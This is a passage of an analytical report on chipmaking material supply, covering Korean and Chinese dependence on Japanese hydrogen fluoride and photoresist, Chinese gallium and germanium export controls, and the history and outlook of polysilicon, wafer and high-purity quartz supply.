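Trade data give a better idea of how much domestic supply grew. In Kim's figures, hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell to 12% of their previous value, while Japan's share of total imports fell from 42.8% to 10.9%. Total imports must therefore have fallen to about 47% of their earlier level (0.12 × 42.8 ÷ 10.9). Stocks could not have covered that gap for 18 months, so Korean production must have replaced much of the missing imports.

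Makioka and Zhang, however, found little change in Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports. They used a broader customs category than Kim's, which in 2018 included about $60 million more of Chinese material. Both results make sense if Korean companies imported less finished acid and more crude acid, which they purified themselves. Korea would then no longer depend on Japan for purification but would still depend on China for the raw material.

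Some Japanese suppliers also moved production to Korea. Investment by four Japanese chemical companies' Korean subsidiaries doubled in 2019, while the parent companies' sales fell over the next two years. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, one of Japan's main producers of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, fell by 88% in the third quarter of 2019, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

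Korea made much less progress with photoresist. Several companies already produced older grades in Korea, and DuPont announced a $28 million resist plant there in January 2020. But import figures show no shift away from Japan by the end of that year, and Japanese companies still supply nearly all the world's EUV resist in 2026.

### Acid prices and new capacity in 2026

Zafar (2026), in *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb*, reports that Formosa Plastics raised its prices in Taiwan in 2026 for hydrofluoric acid and isopropanol, a cleaning solvent, as demand from AI chips and chip packaging grew. The report does not give the size of the increases or estimate a shortfall, and it mentions no fab that could not get supplies.

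Doubling the price of hydrogen fluoride would add little to chipmakers' costs. In 2018, Korea imported about $13 million worth a month, equal to 0.17% of the value of its chip exports.

Suppliers also seem able to respond fairly quickly. Industry sources expect Formosa to add capacity for chipmaking chemicals in the second half of 2026 and possibly more in 2027. Both additions would come well before a fab started in mid-2026 would need acid, and there would be time to build and qualify another plant if suppliers anticipate the demand.

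### China's dependence on Japanese resist

China's fab expansion depends on Japan most heavily for advanced photoresist. Because Chinese fabs lack EUV machines, they make their finest chips, down to 7 nm, by exposing ArF resist several times. *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary from 愛傳媒, says that domestic companies now supply more than 60% of China's g-line and i-line resist, but only 20 to 25% of what the country's more demanding 300 mm fabs use. It puts their share of the KrF resist at less than 5%.

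In late June 2026, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the four main Japanese resist makers had stopped taking orders from China. Neither the companies nor Chinese state media confirmed this. 愛傳媒 points out that China imported 21,100 tonnes of photoresist from Japan in January to May 2026, slightly more than in the same months of 2025. These figures rule out a general ban in those months, but not one that began in June.

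China's import total is also a poor measure of advanced grades. In those five months China imported about eight times the weight of photoresist that Korea bought from Japan in all of 2018, so the total probably includes display materials or other chemicals. A complete halt in ArF resist imports might barely change it. The commentary also includes claims that Japan has lengthened licence reviews to 90 days and that new ArF orders have almost stopped, but these come from a self-published financial outlet. None of this evidence shows that a Chinese fab has lost output.

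Chinese fabs could not store enough ArF resist to last through a long interruption if Japan withheld it. Local governments subsidize fabs' purchases of Chinese resist, and several companies now produce KrF resist in volume. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers are also investing faster in advanced materials. But however much they invest, developing an EUV resist requires testing it on an EUV machine, and Chinese companies have none.

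China and Japan now restrict trade with each other. On 8 September 2026 China began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, another chipmaking chemical, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. China says that Japanese companies sold it at unfairly low prices. The provisional deposits make it more expensive for Chinese fabs to buy from Japan, even if Japan is willing to sell.

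### The American gap

The United States has plenty of ordinary hydrogen fluoride. In 2018 it imported $165 million worth from Mexico and $3.8 million worth from Japan. But McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America* finds that nearly all the ultra-pure hydrogen fluoride used to make advanced chips in the United States comes from Asia.

McKinsey estimates that domestic supply of about 60% of chipmaking materials and chemicals is too small to support the expansion of American fabs. These include hydrofluoric acid and photoresist, for different reasons. American companies can obtain the raw materials and technology for pure acid, but Asian plants have cheaper crude hydrogen fluoride and lower construction and labour costs. Making photoresist in the United States could be profitable, but American companies lack the technology for the ArF and EUV grades.

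McKinsey expects American demand for chipmaking materials to grow from $4 billion a year to about $13 billion by 2030, but it also forecasts that American material consumption would grow by at most 60% over roughly the same period. A shift to more expensive materials could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, so it is uncertain how much demand will grow.

On the higher forecast, suppliers would have to invest about $9 billion to keep up with the fabs, and McKinsey expects companies to fund $5 billion of that. The unfunded $4 billion is less than 1% of the $450 billion that chipmakers have announced for American projects. Suppliers would also need about $1 billion a year to cover the higher cost of operating in the United States, which would add 8% to a $13 billion materials bill. McKinsey puts raw materials at less than 5% of a fab's costs in this analysis, so the total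 cost of making chips would rise by less than 0.4%. Even with the broader 25% share for materials in its earlier work, the increase would be about 2%.

Chipmakers could afford this, but each has a reason to buy cheaper Asian acid while it remains available. A supplier that builds an American plant without long-term contracts therefore risks losing customers to imports. The Korean companies that expanded after 2019 had government support and customers whose main foreign source had just been cut off.

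Imported acid has been enough so far. TSMC's first Arizona fab began producing 4 nm chips in 2025, with early yields similar to those of its established fabs. Arizona would face a shortage only if trade were interrupted or an Asian supplier chose to serve nearby fabs first. Either could leave American fabs short of acid even if there were enough worldwide, and the risk grows with each new fab that relies on the same imports.

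## Gallium and germanium: China's export controls

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium (metal newly extracted from ore) and about two thirds of its germanium. It has required licences to export both since August 2023, and it banned exports of both to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. By October 2026, gallium in Europe cost about 13 times as much as before the controls. There is no documented case of a fab cutting output or opening late for lack of either metal. Most fabs make silicon chips, which need almost no gallium and very little germanium, so a cutoff would hurt a small group of specialised fabs far more than the rest.

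### Which chips need them

Gallium matters most to fabs that use compound semiconductors instead of silicon. Gallium arsenide (GaAs) handles high radio frequencies well and can emit light, so it is used in phone amplifiers and lasers. Gallium nitride (GaN) tolerates higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, which suits it to power converters and radar. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), the US Geological Survey's (USGS) annual summary, attributes 73% of American gallium consumption to integrated circuits and 26% to lasers, LEDs and other optical devices.

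GaAs fabs use far more gallium per wafer than GaN fabs. They build chips on solid GaAs, and a 150 mm wafer of typical thickness contains about 31 grams of gallium. GaN chips often need only a thin film on a silicon wafer. A film 5 micrometres thick on a 200 mm wafer contains 0.8 grams, although the fab uses more because deposition wastes some. At the October 2026 price, the gallium in the GaAs wafer is worth about $100. A blank wafer of that size cost roughly $70 in 2025, judging by American import values, so the price rise could double its cost. This effect is much larger than for neon or helium, though the chips on a finished wafer can be worth thousands of dollars.

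Many of the GaN chips go into military systems. *Beyond Rare Earths*, a 2025 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main new US Navy, Army and Marine Corps radars among the systems that use them. Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many defence uses, but silicon amplifiers already compete with GaAs in cheaper phones.

Germanium goes mainly into optical fibre and infrared lenses. In the United States, semiconductors and solar cells rank behind both uses (Tolcin 2026, *Germanium*). Silicon fabs use it in germane gas to deposit the silicon-germanium layers that transistors in advanced processors depend on. A 50 nm layer covering a whole 300 mm wafer contains about 6 milligrams of germanium if 30% of its atoms are germanium. If the process wastes nine tenths of the germanium, all the wafers in SEMI's 2028 forecast for 7 nm and below would need about one tonne a year, compared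 with world production of 210 tonnes in 2022. Advanced fabs could not do without germane, but they could outbid fibre and lens makers for the small amount they need.

### Refineries rather than ore

Gallium makes up about 50 parts per million of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. An alumina refinery dissolves the bauxite in hot caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves with the aluminium. The refinery reuses the liquid, so gallium builds up in it. To recover the gallium, the refinery passes the liquid through a resin that captures the metal, then strips it off the resin and purifies it to about 99.99%. Another plant purifies it to the 99.9999% or more that chipmaking needs. Zinc smelters can recover both gallium and germanium from the residues left after they leach zinc out of roasted ore. Coal ash is another source of germanium.

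China leads gallium production because its aluminium companies installed equipment to recover the metal. CSIS reports that the state encouraged them to do so, and that their output flooded the market from about 2010. Primary production ended in Kazakhstan in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. In 2025 China made about 900 tonnes, while Japan and Russia together made 9. As Akimitsu points out, gallium has no reported reserves because it is spread thinly through common ores, so geology does not explain why production has a concentration index close to 9,800.

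*On the current and future availability of gallium* (Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues, 2016) estimates how much gallium producers could recover from ore that other industries already process. Because mines publish little about the trace metals in their ore, the researchers used published laboratory analyses to estimate the likely spread of concentrations, then ran random simulations, according to Compound Semiconductor.

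HZDR's *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* (2016), a press release from the German research centre where Frenzel worked, gives the results as 95% ranges for potential annual production: 2,900 to 10,400 tonnes of gallium and 1,200 to 4,300 tonnes of germanium. Producers made 440 tonnes of gallium and 165 tonnes of germanium in 2014. Gallium output has since doubled, but the low estimate is still more than three times the 2025 total. The top of the gallium range is also plausible given the 12,500 tonnes that Kavlak and colleagues calculated for bauxite with perfect recovery.

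Frenzel and colleagues concluded that the main limit on gallium was installed capacity, not the amount of bauxite and zinc ore that other industries process. *On the geological availability of germanium*, by Frenzel, Ketris and Gutzmer, reports at least 119,000 tonnes of recoverable germanium in proven reserves, but 112,000 of those are in coal. Much of the extra supply would have to come from power stations that burn unusually germanium-rich coal.

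### From licences to a ban

China announced the licensing requirement in July 2023 and applied it from 1 August. Exporters had to identify the final user and purpose of each sale. CSIS notes that observers broadly saw the controls as retaliation for American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines.

In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its own controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to American buyers. It also claimed the right to punish companies in any country that passed the metals on to those buyers. In January 2025 it added the resin method of extracting gallium to its list of controlled technologies. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90% of the resin, and industry sources told CSIS that resin exports had stopped. The controls made it harder to build gallium refineries outside China as well as to buy the metal.

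In November 2025, China suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States for a year. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the two-month extension to the timing of the US-China trade truce. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). As of early December 2026, American civilian buyers can apply for Chinese gallium and germanium, but they have no assurance that they can do so after 27 January.

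In January 2026, China announced controls on dual-use exports to Japan, and its shipments of gallium and germanium to the country stopped. Asian Metal's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after four-month hiatus* (2026) reports that China exported 6 tonnes of gallium to Japan in May but had not resumed germanium exports.

### Prices and rerouted trade

The table shows how far gallium prices inside and outside China have diverged. The first two European prices come from the price agency Fastmarkets, and the next comes from Tom's Hardware's *Pricing for key chipmaking material hits 13-year high following Chinese export restrictions*. The European price for May 2025 is from CSIS, the one for May 2026 is from SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026), and the latest is from Euro2day's *Metlen* (2026). The Chinese prices for 2023 and late 2024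 are from USGS's *Gallium* (2025), and the one for February 2024 is from Fastmarkets. The Chinese prices for May 2025 and May 2026 are rough because they come from *Gallium prices up again today* (2026), a post on a share-trading forum.

| Date | Outside China ($ per kg) | Inside China ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 250–265 | 240 |
| February 2024 | 500–550 | 299–313 |
| Late 2024 | 595 (December) | 420 (October) |
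| May 2025 | 687 | About 250 |
| May 2026 | 2,350 (high purity) | Just over 300 |
| October 2026 | 3,350 | No figure |

Purification costs explain part of the price gap in May 2026, but most of it must reflect scarcity outside China. The steepest rise came after China suspended its ban on exports to the United States. The suspension left the 2023 licensing requirement in place, and few exports followed. In May 2026 China exported 6 tonnes of gallium, all of it to Japan, compared with a monthly average of 13 tonnes in 2022.

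Gallium still reached the United States during the ban. Schnebele estimates that American imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025, well above the 19 tonnes that manufacturers reported using, so some buyers were probably stockpiling. Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers kept selling to American customers, although much of their gallium comes from China. Some gallium was also smuggled. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* cites an American company's report that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries.

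Germanium was harder to replace. China exported 36.7 tonnes of the metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. American imports of germanium metal fell by two thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide rose, so combined imports fell by a quarter. The average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025.

### The estimated cost of a full cutoff

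USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates what the United States would lose if China exported neither metal for a year. The model first finds the price at which buyers outside China would want no more than the remaining supply, using the relation

new quantity / old quantity = (new price / old price)^ε

where ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly buyers react to price. USGS estimated ε from past data as −0.53 for gallium and −0.245 for germanium. If the price of gallium rises to 2.58 times its old level, for example, consumption falls to 2.58^−0.53 = 0.605 of what it was.

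The model then reduces the output of the industries that use the metal, and of their customers, while keeping the rest of the economy as close as possible to its previous pattern. The table shows the results for a complete cutoff.

| | Gallium | Germanium | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in quantity outside China | 39.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Price rise outside China | 158% | 26% | – |
| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
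| Range for the loss | $1.7–8.2 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The central estimate of the loss from gallium restrictions is 0.013% of American GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the chip industry. CSIS quotes a loss of $8 billion, which is close to the top of the range. Higher prices cause only 6% of the gallium loss and lost production causes the rest, as would be expected when such materials are a small share of costs. Restricting germanium does less damage because other countries produce more of it and hold larger stocks, which could replace 58% of China's net exports.

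Actual prices have risen much more than in the model's predictions, even without a complete worldwide cutoff. The price of germanium had roughly tripled by 2025, and gallium is at 13 times its old price. Stockpiling may explain part of the rise, and buyers may be less able to cut back than USGS assumed. With a demand elasticity of −0.2, a 13-fold price rise would correspond to the 39.5% fall in consumption in the model's worst case, so the 2026 price does not show that users have lost more gallium than that.

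### New refineries outside China

The table lists the largest gallium projects for which CSIS gives tonnages. The updated dates for the Greek plant come from Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026).

| Project | Planned output (tonnes a year) | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Metlen, Greece | 50 | 2027, full output by 2028 |
| Stade refinery, Germany | 40 | 2027 |
| Pavlodar refinery, Kazakhstan | 15 | Second half of 2026 |
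| Alumina refineries, Western Australia | Up to 40 | No date given |
| Rio Tinto, Quebec | 40 | No date given |

The three projects with dates would produce 105 tonnes a year, equal to two thirds of China's net exports in 2022. Metlen's is the most certain. Semiconductor Today's *Greece’s METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* reports that the plant was under construction in October 2026 and that a Japanese chemical company had agreed to buy up to 16% of its output. An American technology company had already taken about 25%, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. Metlen has begun qualification with pilot-plant samples, which should shorten the wait once the main plant opens. Even so, first output will come about four years after China introduced its licences.

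Metlen claims a production cost below $300 per kilogram, less than a tenth of the current price, but new producers face the risk that the price will fall. China has about 700 tonnes of idle gallium capacity, more than four times its net exports in 2022, and could lower prices by issuing more licences. Move the Needle reports that European customers have been reluctant to sign long contracts because a competitor might later buy cheaper Chinese metal.

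American refining is less advanced. The zinc company Nyrstar proposed a $150 million plant in Tennessee for gallium and germanium, but put it on hold in October 2023. The US government has since granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste. It is also backing a gallium project at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*.

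### Whether fabs lost output

American data show no loss of production through 2025. Manufacturers used 17.8 tonnes of gallium in 2023, 18.7 in 2024 and 19.0 in 2025, and their stocks hardly changed. These figures exclude the gallium in imported GaAs wafers, about 53 tonnes in 2025. Imports of those wafers fell by about a quarter that year, which could mean some fabs made fewer chips. But imports fell much more in 2023, from 424 tonnes of wafers to 163, when China required export licences for only five months. Weak demand probably explains much of the decline.

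Shortages did occur. S&P Global cites an April 2025 survey in which American manufacturers reported acute shortages of critical minerals, especially germanium. South Korean sources told CSIS that some companies had waited months for licences or been refused. None of these reports identifies a fab that slowed down.

There is less evidence for 2026, when prices were highest and Japan lost its Chinese supply for four months. CSIS estimates that Japanese refiners get about 40% of their feedstock from domestic scrap and 60% from Chinese primary gallium. If scrap supply held steady, they would have needed stocks equal to 2.4 months of normal use (0.6 × 4) to maintain full production, but it is not known whether they had that much.

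A company planning a GaAs fab outside China has more reason to worry about gallium supply than one planning a silicon fab, but little reason to cancel. If construction starts now and takes as long as it does for silicon fabs in East Asia, the fab will reach volume production in mid-2029. The Greek plant should be at full output by then, and the German one may be running too. The main risk is that cheap Chinese gallium returns first and the refineries outside China never open.

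## Silicon: polysilicon, wafers and high-purity quartz

Every wafer start uses a silicon wafer, so wafer supply has to grow about as fast as fab output. Silicon is also the clearest example of slow supply expansion. From 2004 to 2008, a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon from which wafer makers grow crystals, held back the solar industry, while chipmakers got most of what they wanted. Wafers ran short in 2021 and 2022, and in 2024 a hurricane shut the mines that supply most of the quartz for growing crystals. No fab is known to have cut output for lack of silicon in any of these episodes.

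### From quartz to polished wafer

Polysilicon plants react silicon metal with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a volatile liquid that they can purify by distillation. They then pass the vapour over thin silicon rods heated to more than 1,000 °C, which leaves pure silicon on the rods (Sun & Wind Energy, *Full steam ahead*, 2006).

A wafer maker breaks up the rods and melts the pieces in a fused quartz crucible. It dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it up, and the silicon freezes onto it as one large crystal. The maker then saws the crystal into slices and polishes them. For many advanced processors, it also grows a thin layer of silicon on the surface, which makes an epitaxial wafer.

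Molten silicon slowly dissolves the quartz crucible, so impurities in the quartz can end up in the crystal. Crucible makers need quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and the best has less than 10. Quartz for making silicon is abundant, but only a few deposits are pure enough for crucibles.

| Stage | Main producers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | Already in oversupply |
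| Polysilicon | China, 93.5%, nearly all for solar panels | 18–24 months to expand a plant, about three years to build one |
| Crystals and wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, more than half | About three years for a new plant |
| High-purity quartz | Two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, more than 80% | About two years for a planned doubling at one of them |

The polysilicon share comes from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage*, and the quartz share from Hunterbrook's *We’ve Got a Lot of People Killed Here*. Schnebele (2026) reports in *Silicon* that oversupply helped push Chinese silicon metal prices in April 2025 to their lowest since 2016.

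### The polysilicon shortage of 2004 to 2008

Until the early 2000s, chipmaking dominated polysilicon demand, at a steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, according to pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?* (2021). The solar industry was so small that it could get most of its silicon from the chip industry's scrap. In January 2004, Germany raised the guaranteed price for solar electricity. Solar installations worldwide grew by 90% that year, while chipmakers' demand for wafers was also rising fast.

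The table uses annual figures from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025). A dash means that it gives no figure.

| Year | Average spot price ($ per kg) | Growth in solar installations | Growth in chip wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 28 | – | – |
| 2004 | 45 | 90% | 23% |
| 2005 | 115 | 35% | – |
| 2006 | 250 | 19% | 21% |
| 2007 | 330 | 62% | 8% |
| 2008 | 360 | 116% | – |
| 2009 | 80 | 25% | −18% |

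Most buyers paid much less than the spot price. In 2006, new long-term contracts set prices of $50 to $80 per kilogram, while some spot buyers paid $330.

In 2005, polysilicon producers predicted that supply would fall short of demand by 4,000 tonnes that year, 6,000 tonnes in 2006 and 20,000 tonnes by 2008, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Polysilicon Shortages Forecast*. An analyst at SEMI expected output of 26,000 tonnes in 2005 and 29,000 tonnes in 2006. Together, these forecasts imply that buyers would be unable to get about 13% of the polysilicon they wanted in 2005 and 17% in 2006.

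Producers responded slowly to the shortage. In Sun & Wind Energy's survey, the eight established companies increased their annual capacity by 8% during 2005, from 29,050 tonnes to 31,500 tonnes. The spot price more than tripled that year. As of 2006, the companies planned to add another 13% that year and 16% in 2007. Their largest planned increase, 35%, was for 2008, four years after the shortage began.

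Construction explains only part of the delay, because more than a year passed before the main expansions began. Producers had built too much capacity before the chip downturn of 1998, and in 2004 they wanted long-term contracts and advance payments before they would build again. Solar companies refused while the spot price was still low. Wacker, a German company and then the second-largest producer, announced its first long-term contracts in April 2005, when the price had reached $80. Expanding a plant then took 18 to 24 months.

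New companies needed longer. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* estimates that designing, building and ramping up a new plant can easily take three years. Unproven technology could make it take longer. The Japanese producer Tokuyama planned to open a small plant using a new process at the end of 2005, but technical problems delayed it until 2007. Tokuyama had put off expanding its conventional production in the meantime.

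Solar companies kept growing by using less silicon per watt. Thinner wafers helped cut their consumption from 13 to 10 grams per watt in 2005, so each kilogram yielded 30% more generating capacity. The companies also used up stocks and bought more scrap from chipmakers. By 2006 stocks were running low, and growth in solar installations fell to 19%, from 35% the year before. At the earlier growth rate, the industry would have installed 13% more panels in 2006. Growth recovered in 2007, mainly because production of thin-film panels, which contain no crystalline silicon, more than doubled.

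Polysilicon supply therefore limited solar growth for a time, although the world had plenty of silicon metal. The shortage was in refining, a stage that Kavlak and colleagues later left out of their test.

### Why chipmakers fared better

In May 2006 Tatsuhiko Shigematsu, the chairman of SEMI's silicon group, warned that polysilicon "may become a major constraint" on wafer supply. Yet wafer shipments in the first quarter of that year were nearly 29% higher than a year earlier, and most of the increase in polysilicon output in 2006 went into chip wafers.

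In *Polysilicon shortage squeezing solar, semi industries*, Koman attributes the chip industry's better position to its long-term contracts. Chip wafer prices rose little at first. According to Evertiq's *Wafer prices to hike* (2005), analysts in mid-2005 expected wafers to cost only about 5% more in 2006, even though polysilicon had gone up by about 25%.

Chipmakers could also afford to outbid solar companies. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams. If crystal growth and sawing waste as much silicon as ends up in the wafer, each wafer takes 0.26 kilograms of polysilicon. The rise in the spot price from $28 per kilogram in 2003 to its peak of $475 in March 2008 would then have added about $115 to the cost of a wafer, which is little compared with the value of the finished chips.

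The same price was ruinous for solar companies. The panel maker SunPower used slightly less than 8 grams of silicon per watt in 2006, well below its competitors. At the peak price, 8 grams cost $3.80, more than the 2004 average price of a whole panel, which was $3.35 per watt.

Some chipmakers may have made the shortage worse by stockpiling. Chip sales rose 7% in the second quarter of 2006 while wafer sales rose 22%, and the consultant Richard Winegarner concluded that chip companies were hoarding. Falling chip prices could explain part of the difference.

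### The glut that followed

High prices attracted dozens of new producers. In 2007, seven companies made more than 90% of the world's polysilicon, and more than 60 others had announced plans to enter the market, according to Boughton. The number of plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010.

Much of the new capacity arrived during the financial crisis, just after Spain had capped its solar subsidies. The spot price fell from $475 to $55 within 15 months. Even analysts who expected a crash underestimated it. Boughton reports a forecast of $200 in 2009 and $100 in 2010. More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013.

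A decade later, another shortage pushed the price of polysilicon to $39 a kilogram in 2022, and Chinese companies expanded their capacity to about 3.25 million tonnes a year by the end of 2024. Unsold stocks had reached 400,000 tonnes by then, and in December 2025 the average spot price was less than $7 a kilogram.

Chipmaking now accounts for only a tiny share of polysilicon use, down from two thirds in 2005. The wafers shipped for chips in 2025 contained about 15,000 tonnes of silicon. If production wasted an equal amount, wafer makers needed 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon, or about 1% of China's capacity to produce it.

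The surplus helps chipmakers little because nearly all of it is solar grade. Chip wafers need purer material, and a producer cannot assume that its plant will meet a customer's specification. Schnebele reports that one American plant stopped making polysilicon after failing to meet its customer's quality and volume requirements.

The solar glut also weakens companies that supply both the solar and chip industries. According to Wacker's *Annual Report 2025*, its polysilicon division's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by half because of low solar sales and prices and high energy costs. The division's chip-grade business performed very well, however, so Wacker has good reason to keep making that grade.

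### The wafer shortage of 2021 and 2022

Chip demand surged during the pandemic, and wafer makers ran out of capacity. In February 2022, SUMCO said it had sold all the 300 mm wafers it could make through 2026. Chipmakers signed long-term contracts, often with advance payments, and wafer makers began building plants they had previously considered too risky.

In September 2021, SUMCO announced an expansion in Japan costing about $2 billion. The German company Siltronic started a €2 billion plant in Singapore the same year. GlobalWafers, based in Taiwan, announced a $5 billion plant in Texas in June 2022. Siltronic opened its plant in June 2024 and GlobalWafers in May 2025, each about three years after the decision to build.

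The size of the wafer shortage is hard to estimate. Worldwide wafer shipments still reached a record 14.7 billion square inches in 2022, so the shortage at most slowed the growth of chip production. Fabs were already running close to full capacity, and many were also waiting for machines, so more wafers might not have produced many more chips.

Demand fell before the new plants opened. SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments to Remain Soft in 2024* (2024) described an industry still recovering from a downturn, and shipments that year were about 12.3 billion square inches, 17% below the record. The contracts only partly protected wafer makers, since some of Siltronic's customers postponed deliveries they had agreed to take.

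Prices also fell. SEMI (2026) reports that wafer makers shipped 5.8% more silicon in 2025, but their revenue fell 1.2%, to $11.4 billion. Average revenue per square inch therefore fell about 7%, to 88 cents, although a change in the mix of wafers could explain some of the drop. At 88 cents per square inch, a 300 mm wafer costs $96.

### The closure of the Spruce Pine mines in 2024

Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine high-purity quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. On 26 September 2024 both stopped work as Hurricane Helene approached. Floods then cut roads, power and communications. On 1 October neither company could say when it would reopen, according to the Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024).

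Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024) reports that Sibelco restarted production and shipments on 10 October, two weeks after the shutdown. The Quartz Corp took longer, but Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2025) found that both companies had suffered only minor damage and were able to return to full capacity in October. If both had lost five full weeks, the world would have lost about 8% of a year's supply. The actual loss was probably smaller because Sibelco reopened earlier.

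Existing stocks covered the shortfall. The Quartz Corp (2024) said it had plenty of unprocessed quartz at its purification plant in Norway, as well as finished stock, and that its customers had stocks of their own. TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Infineon expected no significant disruption.

Wafer shipments fell from 3.21 billion square inches in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.90 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to 3.33 billion in the second quarter, above the level before the hurricane. The first-quarter decline is weak evidence of a quartz shortage, because shipments also fell at the start of 2026, when demand was strong and the mines were open.

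A closure of many months would have been much more serious. Goodin lists no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most uses. China announced large new reserves in April 2025, but its first tests gave a purity of 99.995 to 99.998%, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine, so the Chinese quartz contains at least two to five times as much impurity. It may still be good enough for some solar crucibles, which would leave more American quartz for chip wafers.

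Weak solar demand has made a shortage less likely for now. The newer edition of Goodin's summary, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026), puts the highest price at $12,000 a tonne in 2025, down from $20,000 in 2023. Both companies still continued their expansion plans. Sibelco announced in 2023 that it would spend $200 million to double its Spruce Pine capacity, and Project Blue reported that the expansion was on track to finish by 2025. Production of high-purity quartz is among the most concentrated in the chip supply chain, but producers are currently adding capacity faster than chipmaking is growing.

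### Wafer supply in 2026

The wafer surplus is shrinking quickly. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.76 billion square inches, 13.4% more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total 15 billion, slightly more than the 2022 record.

In October 2025, SEMI (2025) expected silicon wafer shipments to grow about 6.5% a year and reach a record 15.5 billion square inches in 2028. A year later, it forecast growth of 11.8% for 2026 alone and shipments of 17 billion square inches in 2029, according to DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%* (2026). Fab capacity grows by only about 5% in 2026, so most of the additional wafers must be going to existing fabs that are running closer to capacity or rebuilding their wafer stocks. The newer forecast implies that shipments will grow 5.7%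 a year from 2026 to 2029, close to the expected growth in fab capacity.

Wafer makers could probably meet this demand for the next few years. They would need to ship 2.3 billion square inches more in 2029 than in 2022. GlobalWafers planned its Texas plant for as many as 1.2 million wafers a month, which alone would provide 1.6 billion square inches a year, and the plants in Singapore and Japan add to this. But GlobalWafers is building in stages and will complete the later ones only if it expects to sell the wafers.

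There may also be shortages of particular wafers that do not show in the total. According to SEMI's annual results, the growth in 2025 came largely from advanced epitaxial wafers for processors and polished wafers for high-bandwidth memory. A plant that makes 200 mm wafers for car chips cannot supply either market, and only some wafer factories make 300 mm wafers.

Prices have begun to recover. *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026) lists silicon wafers among the materials whose prices were rising in August, partly because of higher energy and raw-material costs. In July, Ginji Yada, a SUMCO executive who chairs SEMI's silicon group, said that chipmakers were investing heavily in capacity and that he expected wafer demand to keep growing (SEMI, 2026). Wafer makers benefit when customers expect demand to grow, but the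 shipment figures support his view.

### Why wafer makers wait

A new wafer plant needs many years of high output to recover its cost. If GlobalWafers' Texas plant sold 1.2 million wafers a month at $96 each, its sales would be about $1.4 billion a year. The plant's planned cost of $5 billion equals more than three and a half years of those sales, before GlobalWafers pays for polysilicon, electricity or staff.

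Demand has often fallen short of expectations within that time. Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipment consensus forecast* reports that SEMI's 2006 survey of wafer makers predicted growth in shipments every year through 2009. In 2009 demand fell by 18%. A company that began a three-year project based on the 2006 forecast would have opened its plant during a slump, much as Siltronic did in 2024.

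Chipmakers have also used periods of surplus to force prices down. Winegarner described "reverse auctions" in the early 2000s, in which a chip company put all its suppliers on a call and made them compete to offer the lowest price. Suppliers who remembered this were reluctant to build capacity when the same customers later wanted more polysilicon.

A chipmaker could fund all the wafer capacity its new fab needs for less than 1% of the fab's cost. GlobalWafers' plan works out at about $4,200 per wafer of monthly capacity, while IBS estimates $560,000 for a 2 nm fab. Advance payments are a practical way to fund wafer capacity because the chipmaker then shares the loss if demand falls.

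But a chipmaker has little reason to pay in advance while wafers are plentiful, and a new wafer plant takes slightly longer to build than a fab in East Asia. If wafer makers commit to more plants only after new fabs have used up the surplus, chipmakers could be short of wafers for about three years.

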